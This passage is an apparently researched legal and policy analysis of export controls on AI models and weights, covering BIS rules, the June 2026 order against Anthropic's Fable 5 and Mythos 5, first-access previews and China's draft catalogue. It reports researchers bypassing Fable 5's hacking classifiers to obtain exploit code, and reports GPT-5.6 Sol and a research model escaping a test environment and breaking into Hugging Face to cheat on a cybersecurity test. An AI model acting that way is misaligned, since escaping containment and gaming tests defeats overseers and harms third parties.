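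BIS published the rule in the last week of the Biden administration and gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13, under President Trump, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule burdened industry, harmed relations with countries placed in a second tier, and "stifled American innovation." None of these objections is specific to weights. The burden and the country tiers mattered far more for chips, which companies were buying in large numbers, than for weights, because the entry for weights covered no existing model when BIS wrote it. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that licensing weights was a bad idea.

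For 18 months after the announcement, the regulations still required a license to export covered weights. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, instructed enforcement staff not to apply the rule while formal rescission was pending. A laboratory that exported covered weights without a license during that period would have been relying on the agency's promise not to enforce the rule.

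BIS at first planned to rescind only parts of the rule and replace them with a more streamlined framework. In February 2026 it sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House budget office for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The rule BIS issued in November has a different title and regulatory number, so it probably began as a separate project.

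### What the November 2026 rule controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS stated that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced." Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the deletions, which include the 4E091 classification, the foreign direct product rule for weights, and the Artificial Intelligence Authorization exception. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the separate product rule for advanced chips made abroad, including its worldwide reach.

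BIS replaced the old framework with restrictions on supplying chips to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. A data center that begins such a service after receiving its chips also needs a license. A separate provision requires licenses for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It does not apply to recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States, if the supplier reports the transactions to BIS each month.

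One part of the rule comes close to regulating models. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as extending the data center control to computing that a customer from outside China rents, if that customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The license still concerns the chips, so a Chinese company that already has suitable chips at home could buy a closed American model and receive the file without triggering this rule. If it rented 400 advanced chips in Malaysia, the rule would cover the data center.

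The rule is interim final, so it is in force while BIS accepts comments until January 19, 2027. BIS could change it afterwards, but the published version contains no replacement for 4E091. Congress has not enacted a replacement either. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but WilmerHale reported in November that it had not become law. The bill would let BIS control remote access to American technology but would not itself list weights. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it.

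### Controls that BIS could use now

Closed American weights remain subject to the EAR, most likely as EAR99 items. The laboratory in the invented sale could probably deliver its file to an ordinary Japanese or Brazilian company without a license. It could not deliver the file to Iran, to a buyer whose Entity List restrictions cover EAR99 items, or to a buyer it knew would use the model for military intelligence in China. In May 2025 BIS also warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of such uses. Because these rules depend on the recipient's identity and intentions, they give little protection against a respectable buyer that later loses or resells the file.

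BIS could restore a general license requirement by writing a new list entry. ECRA exempts most export rules from the usual duty to invite public comment first, so an entry can take effect on the day it is published. Preparing it takes most of the time. BIS and other agencies studied the AI Diffusion Rule for about a year, and BIS then allowed four months for compliance. Reusing the old text of 4E091 would shorten the drafting, but BIS would have to decide whether 10²⁶ operations was still a sensible threshold.

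A quicker route is the temporary classification known as 0Y521. BIS can use it for an item that no entry covers if controlling the item would protect a significant military or intelligence advantage or serve foreign policy. The Departments of Defense and State must agree. The Y stands for the type of item, so BIS would still have to decide whether weights are software (0D521) or technology (0E521). Once BIS publishes the listing, exports to every country except Canada need a license, and almost no license exceptions apply.

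The classification lasts one year. BIS can renew it twice, for a year each time, if the United States has proposed the control to the relevant group of allied exporting countries. Any further extension requires a special finding by the head of BIS. If the classification expires before BIS moves the item to a regular entry, the item becomes EAR99. In January 2020, BIS used the procedure for a narrow kind of AI software, which trains neural networks to analyze satellite and aerial imagery.

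Section 1758 of ECRA provides a slower process for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Agencies must consider whether other countries are developing the technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether it would slow the technology's spread, and they must let the public comment. If the technology qualifies, BIS must at least require a license for exports to countries under an American embargo, including an arms embargo such as the one on China. The State Department then proposes the control to allied countries, and if they have not adopted it after three years, the agencies reconsider whether to continue alone. BIS named AI as a candidate when it first asked for comments in November 2018, but it did not control frontier weights until 2025, when it used an ordinary list entry instead of this process.

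| Route | Steps before it takes effect | Likely time | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| New list entry | Agency review and publication | Months to a year of preparation | Until BIS changes it |
| 0Y521 | Agreement of Defense and State, then publication | Probably weeks to months | One year, normally three at most |
| Section 1758 | Agency study, public comment and publication | Probably a year or more | Until BIS changes it, with a review if allies do not join |

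The times for the last two routes are estimates, since the law sets no deadline for either. Even 0Y521 might come too late for a sale with delivery in sixty days if officials first learned of the sale when the parties signed. All three routes also require BIS to describe a class of weights publicly. A letter to a single company avoids both the delay and the public description, and the Commerce Department chose that method for Anthropic in June 2026.

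## The June 2026 order to Anthropic and the first-access arrangement

The fastest way for BIS to create a license requirement is an is-informed letter, in which it tells one company that certain exports now need a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that ECRA authorizes these unpublished notices. BIS has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often as a step toward a public restriction. Nvidia received letters about its exports to China as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

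BIS needs a ground in its existing regulations to send such a letter. One ground is a risk that the export will contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Another, in § 744.22(b) of the EAR, is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries or serve their purposes. BIS does not have to write a new rule. It finds that such a risk exists and notifies the company. The requirement then takes effect immediately, with no public comment period (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

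Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that an is-informed letter does not require formal sign-off from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy (S&P Global, 2026). Those departments do review license applications, so a request to export a single copy under such a letter can get more scrutiny than the letter itself did.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to a few trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity work, under a program called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was available to the public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for potentially harmful hacking work.

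Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around those safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Accounts of what followed conflict. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

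At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models. The requirement also covered releasing them to foreign persons inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. HSF Kramer and Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) put the time to comply at about ninety minutes. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that Anthropic could apply for individual licenses through the agency's online portal, and that violations carried criminal and civil penalties. The requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it.

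Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company described this as recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that the US National Security Agency, another user, was also affected. Commerce did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on June 16.

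On June 26, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for organizations named in an annex to a second letter, around 100 of them according to Nextgov. The exemption covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could choose its users.

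Lutnick withdrew the remaining requirements on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to proactively detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments." Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so.

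| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Open to selected organizations | Open to the public |
| June 12 | License needed for every foreign person; off for everyone in practice | License needed for every foreign person; off for everyone in practice |
| June 26 | No license needed for listed organizations or for Anthropic's foreign employees | No change |
| June 30 | No license needed | No license needed; service resumes July 1 |

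### The government's case on the facts

Much of the evidence for the government's view of the danger comes from Anthropic. The company says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel. Fable 5 contained the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept these abilities from the public.

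The government also feared diversion. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's first letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. A ban limited to those countries would have been easy to evade, because a hacking unit can open an account through a company in another country. The risk of distillation strengthens the case for a broader ban, since Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have trained their models on its models' answers. Because Fable 5 was already on sale, officials who shared these concerns had a reason not to wait for a public rule.

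Anthropic disputed how dangerous the bypass was. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit. If these results are right, the order did not keep foreign hackers from doing anything the reported technique made possible. A later technique could still be harmful, and Anthropic has said that someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of a model's harmful abilities.

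Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because Anthropic was testing its own product and the government has not published its evaluation. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own risk assessment, which he attributed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI held that view of the original safeguards, the emergency is harder to explain.

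Anthropic made a modest fix by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. This supports both the government's claim that the weakness was fixable and Anthropic's claim that it did not justify a worldwide recall.

Some critics suspected that the export order was retaliation. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan to restrict comparable models from other developers. In August, a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic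 were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). That ruling came in a separate case and did not decide whether the export order was lawful.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on § 744.22(b) and on 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which is part of section 1758 of ECRA, the section that sets out the process for emerging and foundational technologies. The provision allows interim controls on technologies essential to national security, such as informing a person that a license is required. On its face, that example describes an is-informed letter.

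Agencies are supposed to identify the technology through an interagency study with public comment before controlling it. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a June 18 letter to Lutnick, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether his department had done this and, if not, on what authority it had skipped the process. The government could reply that an interim control is useful because it comes before a long study ends. But "interim" could equally mean the period between identifying a technology and writing its permanent rule. The second reading fits the structure of the section better, since under the first BIS could avoid the study whenever it chose.

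Section 744.22(b) does not require a prior study. It also covers any item subject to the EAR, so BIS did not have to prove that the models counted as technology rather than software. Its weakness as a basis for the order is that it requires a connection to military intelligence in particular countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence services. However, it finds no precedent for using this ground to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

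A worldwide requirement makes some sense as a guard against diversion. BIS used similar reasoning for weights in 2025, but in a general rule with an exception for allied companies. Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require licenses for "specific" exports, and an order covering all exports to all foreigners does not easily fit that description. The June order covered Canadian programmers and British government testers as well as possible Chinese front companies. Within two weeks BIS had drawn up a list of acceptable recipients, which suggests that a narrower order was possible.

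Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. A court might excuse that omission if the government could show the court classified evidence. Even then, both grounds would apply only to exports, reexports and transfers, so the order's effect on ordinary users depends on whether using a hosted model counts as one of these.

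### Is hosted access an export?

When someone abroad uses Fable 5, only the model's answer leaves the United States. For a foreign user inside the United States, the deemed export rule applies only if technology or source code is released to them.

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that such use is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that companies widely relied on these opinions and that they were still on the agency's website when the June order arrived. In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Agencies can change their interpretations, but BIS did not publicly explain this change.

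The government could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to a transfer, because a model's answers eventually reveal what it can do. *Harvard Law Review* responds with a comparison to object code, which the deemed export rule excludes even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backward from it to something like the source code. The possibility of laborious extraction therefore does not amount to a release. The comparison works well for foreign users inside the United States but is less useful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. Even so, distillation takes a very large number of questions, and a theory based on it would treat a foreigner's request for a cake recipe as a release of the entire model.

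Rozenshtein offers the government a better theory, in which the controlled item is the model's answer. Working instructions for a controlled hacking tool could count as technology, because a person needs them to make or use the tool, and the provider clearly sends them to the user. This theory would justify controlling dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking every foreign user only if the model's filters could not separate those answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed. It also fits the order poorly, because Lutnick required licenses for the models themselves and, as Mayer Brown observes, did not identify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use.

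Treating access as receipt of the model creates another problem for the government. The EAR exclude published software, and Fable 5 was available to the general public. *Harvard Law Review* presents this exclusion as a plausible defense for Anthropic. The defense is probably weak, because nobody could download the model or pass it on. But the government would have difficulty making that argument while also claiming that users had received the model.

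Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, the bill that would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. A bill that has not become law is limited evidence, since members may vote for one only to remove doubt about an agency's authority. But together with the three opinions, it makes the government's position difficult to defend. The better view is that ordinary use of a hosted model is not an export under the current regulations, although an answer that gives the user controlled technology might be.

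On that view, Anthropic may not have needed a license to keep serving most foreign customers, because the letter required one only for exports, transfers and releases. But the company would have risked criminal penalties by continuing without one, and it had ninety minutes to decide. An is-informed letter can therefore stop conduct that the law may not cover, at least until a court rules.

### Why a letter about weights would be stronger

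Suppose BIS learns of the hypothetical $2 billion sale ten days before delivery and sends the laboratory a letter requiring a license to transfer the weights to that buyer. Delivering the file would send it out of the United States, which is a straightforward export however BIS classifies the weights. BIS would not need to argue that a conversation with a model is a release.

Legal commentators who doubted the June order made a similar distinction. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit for the export control authorities," and *Harvard Law Review* describes access to weights as probably a release of technology. The deemed export rule could therefore apply to a laboratory's foreign researchers even though it does not apply to the laboratory's customers. A letter covering everyone would bar those researchers from the weights, including some whom the laboratory might need to fix a security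 problem. BIS could avoid this by limiting the letter to the proposed buyer.

A single buyer also makes the finding on diversion easier to support, because officials could examine its owners, customers and security to judge whether a Chinese or Russian intelligence service was likely to obtain the weights. The risk is more serious than with an online account because the laboratory could not switch the model off after delivery.

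The letter would still not cover every sale. If the buyer were a well-guarded Japanese company with no connection to military intelligence, § 744.22(b) would give BIS little basis for acting, and BIS might have to defend an interim control under ECRA or create a temporary 0Y521 classification. A letter would also not stop a sale to another American company.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic chose to negotiate with the government, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and relies on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., asking the court to vacate the order and to block its enforcement in the meantime.

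Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. It also claimed that the models and their answers were informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. The Next Web reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors could move ahead while its staff had no access.

No ruling or dismissal has been reported in Legion's lawsuit. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which ended the harm that an injunction would have prevented and may have made the case moot. No court is known to have decided whether the June order was lawful or whether hosted access is an export, so BIS can repeat its interpretation, and the next recipient of such an order will have no judgment to rely on.

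### First access under the executive order

On June 2, ten days before the government sent the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which took a gentler approach. It invites developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. Classified benchmarks are to determine which models are covered. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to share information about software vulnerabilities.

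Officials want early access so they have time to prepare defenses. In May, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) had proposed a voluntary testing period. It cited the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Anthropic's earlier Mythos model could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, a task that would take a person 20 hours. Under the proposal, CAISI would test a model two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found a serious threat, the federal cybersecurity agency could warn hospitals, local governments and businesses, and help them repair their systems.

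They favored a voluntary arrangement partly because they doubted that the president could impose a mandatory one. They found that no provision of the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, fitted compulsory disclosure of a model. The executive order avoids the problem by stating that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

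The preview can last up to 30 days, but descriptions differ on what follows it. According to Nextgov and Sobhan, it comes before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. According to S&P Global, it comes before public release, and officials also help choose those partners during it. If the first description is right, a laboratory could wait longer than 30 days to release a model publicly, and these accounts mention no limit on the additional wait.

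OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 roughly followed this sequence before the government had completed its framework. The company showed the government its plans and the models' abilities. On June 26, at the government's request, it released three GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news," and OpenAI said government access reviews should not become the long-term norm. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch. The restriction therefore lasted at least twelve days, although no public license requirement applied to the models.

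### What the government gets and what binds the company

After the June dispute, Anthropic listed what it would provide. For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, with its own technical staff working alongside the testers. It also offered computing power for government research, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and advance copies of its threat reports, but the list does not include a copy of the weights.

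The executive order does not require developers to take part. Anthropic has an additional reason to cooperate, because Lutnick lifted the controls in return for commitments that covered future models. He reserved the right to restore the license requirement if Anthropic breaks them. Other developers have made no such deal, but they know what happened to Anthropic. When a House member asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler answered that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models."

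This pressure is limited by the strength of the legal theory behind it. It is strongest against a developer that sells hosted access and cannot withstand even a short shutdown. It would be weaker against a laboratory that is willing to go to court, or one that serves only American customers and employs no foreign researchers. BIS could make the same threat on much stronger legal grounds against a planned export of weights.

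First access differs from an option to buy in what the government obtains and what it can enforce.

| | First access under the order | Purchase option |
|---|---|---|
| What the government obtains | Use of the model for testing | The right to acquire the weights on agreed or statutory terms |
| Payment for the model | None | A set or determinable price |
| If the laboratory refuses | The order provides no remedy | A court could enforce the right or award damages |
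| Effect on another buyer | None by itself | The owner cannot freely sell what the option covers |
| When the period ends | The preview is over | The right lapses unless the government has used it |

In the hypothetical sale, first access would still help officials decide whether to use an option or another power, because a government should know what a model can do before paying $2 billion for it.

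A preview before release also starts too late for some dangers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Spencer Fane reports that the models did this to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The research model had no planned launch, so there was no date from which to count back 30 days. Thieves could also steal a laboratory's weights before it offered anyone a preview.

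### An approval system without published rules

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June order and the GPT-5.6 request together amount to "de facto licensing." Lutnick's account supports this. He said in a post on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). A developer that expects to need approval will seek it despite the executive order's disclaimer.

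The think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the government's action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects to unpublished standards that the president can apply selectively. It imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing the other. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic similarly supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process is transparent, set out in statute and based on technical facts.

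Defenders of the voluntary approach value its speed and flexibility. Ball and Frazier thought it could work with existing agencies and help laboratories avoid heavier regulation. Kessler told Congress that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. HSF Kramer concludes from Anthropic's experience that cooperation may bring faster and better results than a lawsuit. That advice is useful to companies, but if they follow it, the government's legal claims may go untested.

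The executive order gave officials until August 1 to complete the framework. On August 3 an official said it was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The same day, five Democratic senators asked the administration which standards and legal powers it would use to restrict models, and how a company could challenge a decision.

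Secrecy is harder to justify for the procedure, the deadlines or a company's right to respond than for the benchmarks. Secrecy also favors companies that have already dealt with officials. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right was calling for publication.

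The framework was still unpublished on October 13. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question could matter a great deal for weights, because a ban on sharing models with foreign governments during the preview would briefly halt some transfers. Nobody outside the process can tell whether such a ban exists.

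On September 29, six technology companies signed a separate, voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with the government review planned in June. Administration officials and the signatories set deadlines on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027.

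The government's own capacity to test models is uncertain. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported in November that CAISI, whose new name refers to "super intelligence," had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

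## Export controls in China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

China has gone further than the European Union or the United Kingdom towards requiring export licences for model weights. Its draft rules name model weights explicitly, while the other two cover them mainly through general rules on dangerous end uses. Under all three systems, sending a file abroad electronically can be an export, even when the sender and recipient belong to the same company.

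### China's catalogue

China has kept a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export since 2001. The commerce ministry, MOFCOM, and the Ministry of Science and Technology maintain it under the Foreign Trade Law. According to MOFCOM's July 2025 statement on the catalogue, prohibited technology may not be exported, restricted technology needs a license, and unlisted technology can be exported freely if the exporter registers the contract. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that the catalogue is separate from China's controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

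Chinese exporters of restricted technology need approval twice, according to Mondaq's 2025 guide for Chinese technology companies, *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规*. Before signing a contract, the exporter applies to the provincial commerce department, and the science authorities review the technology. If they agree, the exporter receives a letter of intent and can sign the contract and then apply for the license. In the hypothetical $2 billion sale, a Chinese laboratory with restricted weights would therefore have to seek approval before it had a binding deal. An American exporter can sign first and make delivery conditional on a license.

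The same guide reports that few companies have applied for licenses and received them. Officials decide case by case and do not publish the results. The guide suggests that a company's market share, fame and influence on public opinion may also affect whether officials review an export and what they decide. An exporter therefore learns little from the catalogue about how officials will treat its case.

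The ministries revised the catalogue in 2008, 2020, 2023 and July 2025. Before the 2025 revision, it listed 24 prohibited and 110 restricted technologies. The revision removed three entries, including one on traditional Chinese architecture, and added one on battery cathode materials. ChinaTalk observes that recent additions have mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and batteries, where other countries depend on Chinese production.

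### TikTok's algorithm as a precedent

In 2020 the first Trump administration threatened to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business to an American company. The Straits Times recounts that Beijing responded by adding algorithms to its export control catalogue. The new entry restricted exports of technology for sending users personalized information based on data analysis. Its control text, which Mondaq quotes, lists methods for learning a user's preferences from large amounts of data, sensing them in real time, modeling content and matching it to users. It also lists the large-scale computing behind recommendation algorithms.

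The text covers TikTok's algorithm, the part of the app a buyer would most want, without mentioning TikTok by name. ByteDance could no longer sell the algorithm abroad without a Chinese license, which gave Beijing a veto over the sale that Washington was demanding. ByteDance eventually agreed to license the algorithm to an American joint venture while keeping ownership of it.

The ministries added this entry while a sale was already under discussion, and they could likewise add one while a laboratory is negotiating the sale of its weights. Officials may rarely apply the entry, despite its broad wording. According to Mondaq, it could cover recommendation systems at a great many internet companies, yet few have declared them.

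### What Announcement 48 would add

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), known in English as Announcement 48. It proposes 40 additions to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest cover biomedicine and solar power. By the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's count, the ministries would prohibit the export of six of the AI technologies and restrict the export of 17.

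The table lists the main AI entries, based on Akin's account. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions, such as operating other software, with little supervision.

| Subject | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | No entry based on size or rank | Weights, source code, architecture and other core technology of models above the draft's thresholds |
| Training data | Models provided as services after training on China's "core data" | Models provided as services after training on "important data" |
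| Hacking | Systems that generate and disguise malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |
| Agents | High-performance agents for those same sensitive settings | Planning, tool use and cooperation between agents, above set levels |
| Fake media | Certain systems that verify whether content is authentic | Other highly accurate detection systems |
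| Hardware | No entry | Some chip designs, and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips |

A laboratory can apply for a license to export a restricted model, offer safeguards and perhaps complete the sale. It cannot apply for a license to export a prohibited model, which it can lawfully sell only to buyers in China.

The data entries could cover models of any size. According to The Straits Times, China's cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, to include information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Core data is a narrower and more sensitive class. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that the entries can apply even if the data never leaves China, because they control the model made from it. If a hospital group's patient records were important data, the group could need a license to export the weights of a diagnostic model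 trained on them, even if every record stayed in China.

The draft makes two exceptions for important data. One covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data, but the exporter must also show that the data did not substantially improve research capability in core technologies of the field, that it took security measures, and that the model does not reproduce the data. If officials count in tokens, a 20-trillion-token training set could include up to 20 billion tokens of important data. Neither exception lifts restrictions based on a model's size or rank, and the draft makes no similar exceptions for core data.

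### Hosted access and technology already public

In its questions and answers on the announcement, MOFCOM says a company is exporting a model if restricted technology moves out of China. On that basis, the ministry does not count hosted access to a restricted model or "lightweight" deployment on a user's own device as exports.

These assurances mention only restricted models. The draft would prohibit the export of models trained on core data, and it defines them partly by their being "provided as a service", so a company that offered one to foreigners through an API could not safely rely on the assurances. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that a provider of a restricted model must separately assess any controlled documents or model files it sends along with the model's answers, and that nobody has yet defined lightweight deployment. A small compressed model on a phone presumably qualifies,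 but a full set of weights on a customer's server probably does not, even if the contract calls it lightweight.

Akin reads the exclusion for technology already in the public domain as applying to every AI entry, including the prohibited ones.

### The duty to register now

The licensing rules are still a draft, but the interim duty to register exports has applied since the day of the announcement. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. When they register, they give details of both parties, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. The duty also covers exports already under way. For example, if a laboratory had licensed its weights to a Brazilian company in September and still owed it the final version, it would have had to register before sending that version.

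The first two of the four triggers for registration are assigning ownership abroad and licensing technology for use abroad. Because both trigger registration, presenting a sale as a long license does not avoid it.

The third trigger is a change in the technology's owner or actual controller to a foreign entity. Before the announcement, according to Mondaq, local commerce departments disagreed about whether takeovers were exports. Some thought a change in a company's shareholders could transfer technology through investment. Others thought transfer through investment meant only contributing technology in exchange for shares, and that a takeover was not an export if the same company still owned the technology. The new trigger is consistent with the first view where control passes abroad. ChinaTalk connects it with Meta's reversed purchase of Manus. It remains uncertain whether the trigger covers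 minority investments, because a foreign shareholder may have considerable influence over a laboratory without clearly controlling it.

The fourth trigger covers any further cases that MOFCOM adds by notice. MOFCOM could presumably use it much as BIS uses an is-informed letter, to reach a transfer that the first three triggers miss, but only to require registration.

Registration gives the state advance notice of an export, but MOFCOM's announcement sets no waiting period after registration and includes no stated power to refuse it. Officials who want to block an export therefore need another power. ChinaTalk found no earlier catalogue revision with an interim registration system, and thinks Beijing is collecting data to decide what to license.

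Early evidence suggests that registration is not a heavy burden. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading AI companies, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, all within six days of the announcement (IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*). However, the broadcaster had an obvious interest in reassuring the industry, and two prominent companies may have received quicker attention than a small one would.

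### Open release and transfers within a group

The first publication of restricted weights counts as an export, and MOFCOM proposes "automatic licensing" for it. MOFCOM's Chinese phrase for the procedure means roughly that the export can go ahead as soon as the company reports it. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* translates this as allowing exports to proceed upon registration.

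MOFCOM has not explained whether officials could withhold an automatic license for a model that worried them. If they could, a laboratory would need the state's consent to publish; otherwise, the process would be little more than a way to notify the state. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute whom Shivam cites, said the practical meaning of the process remained uncertain. The proposal offers automatic licensing only for restricted technology, so it provides no lawful way to publish prohibited technology for the first time.

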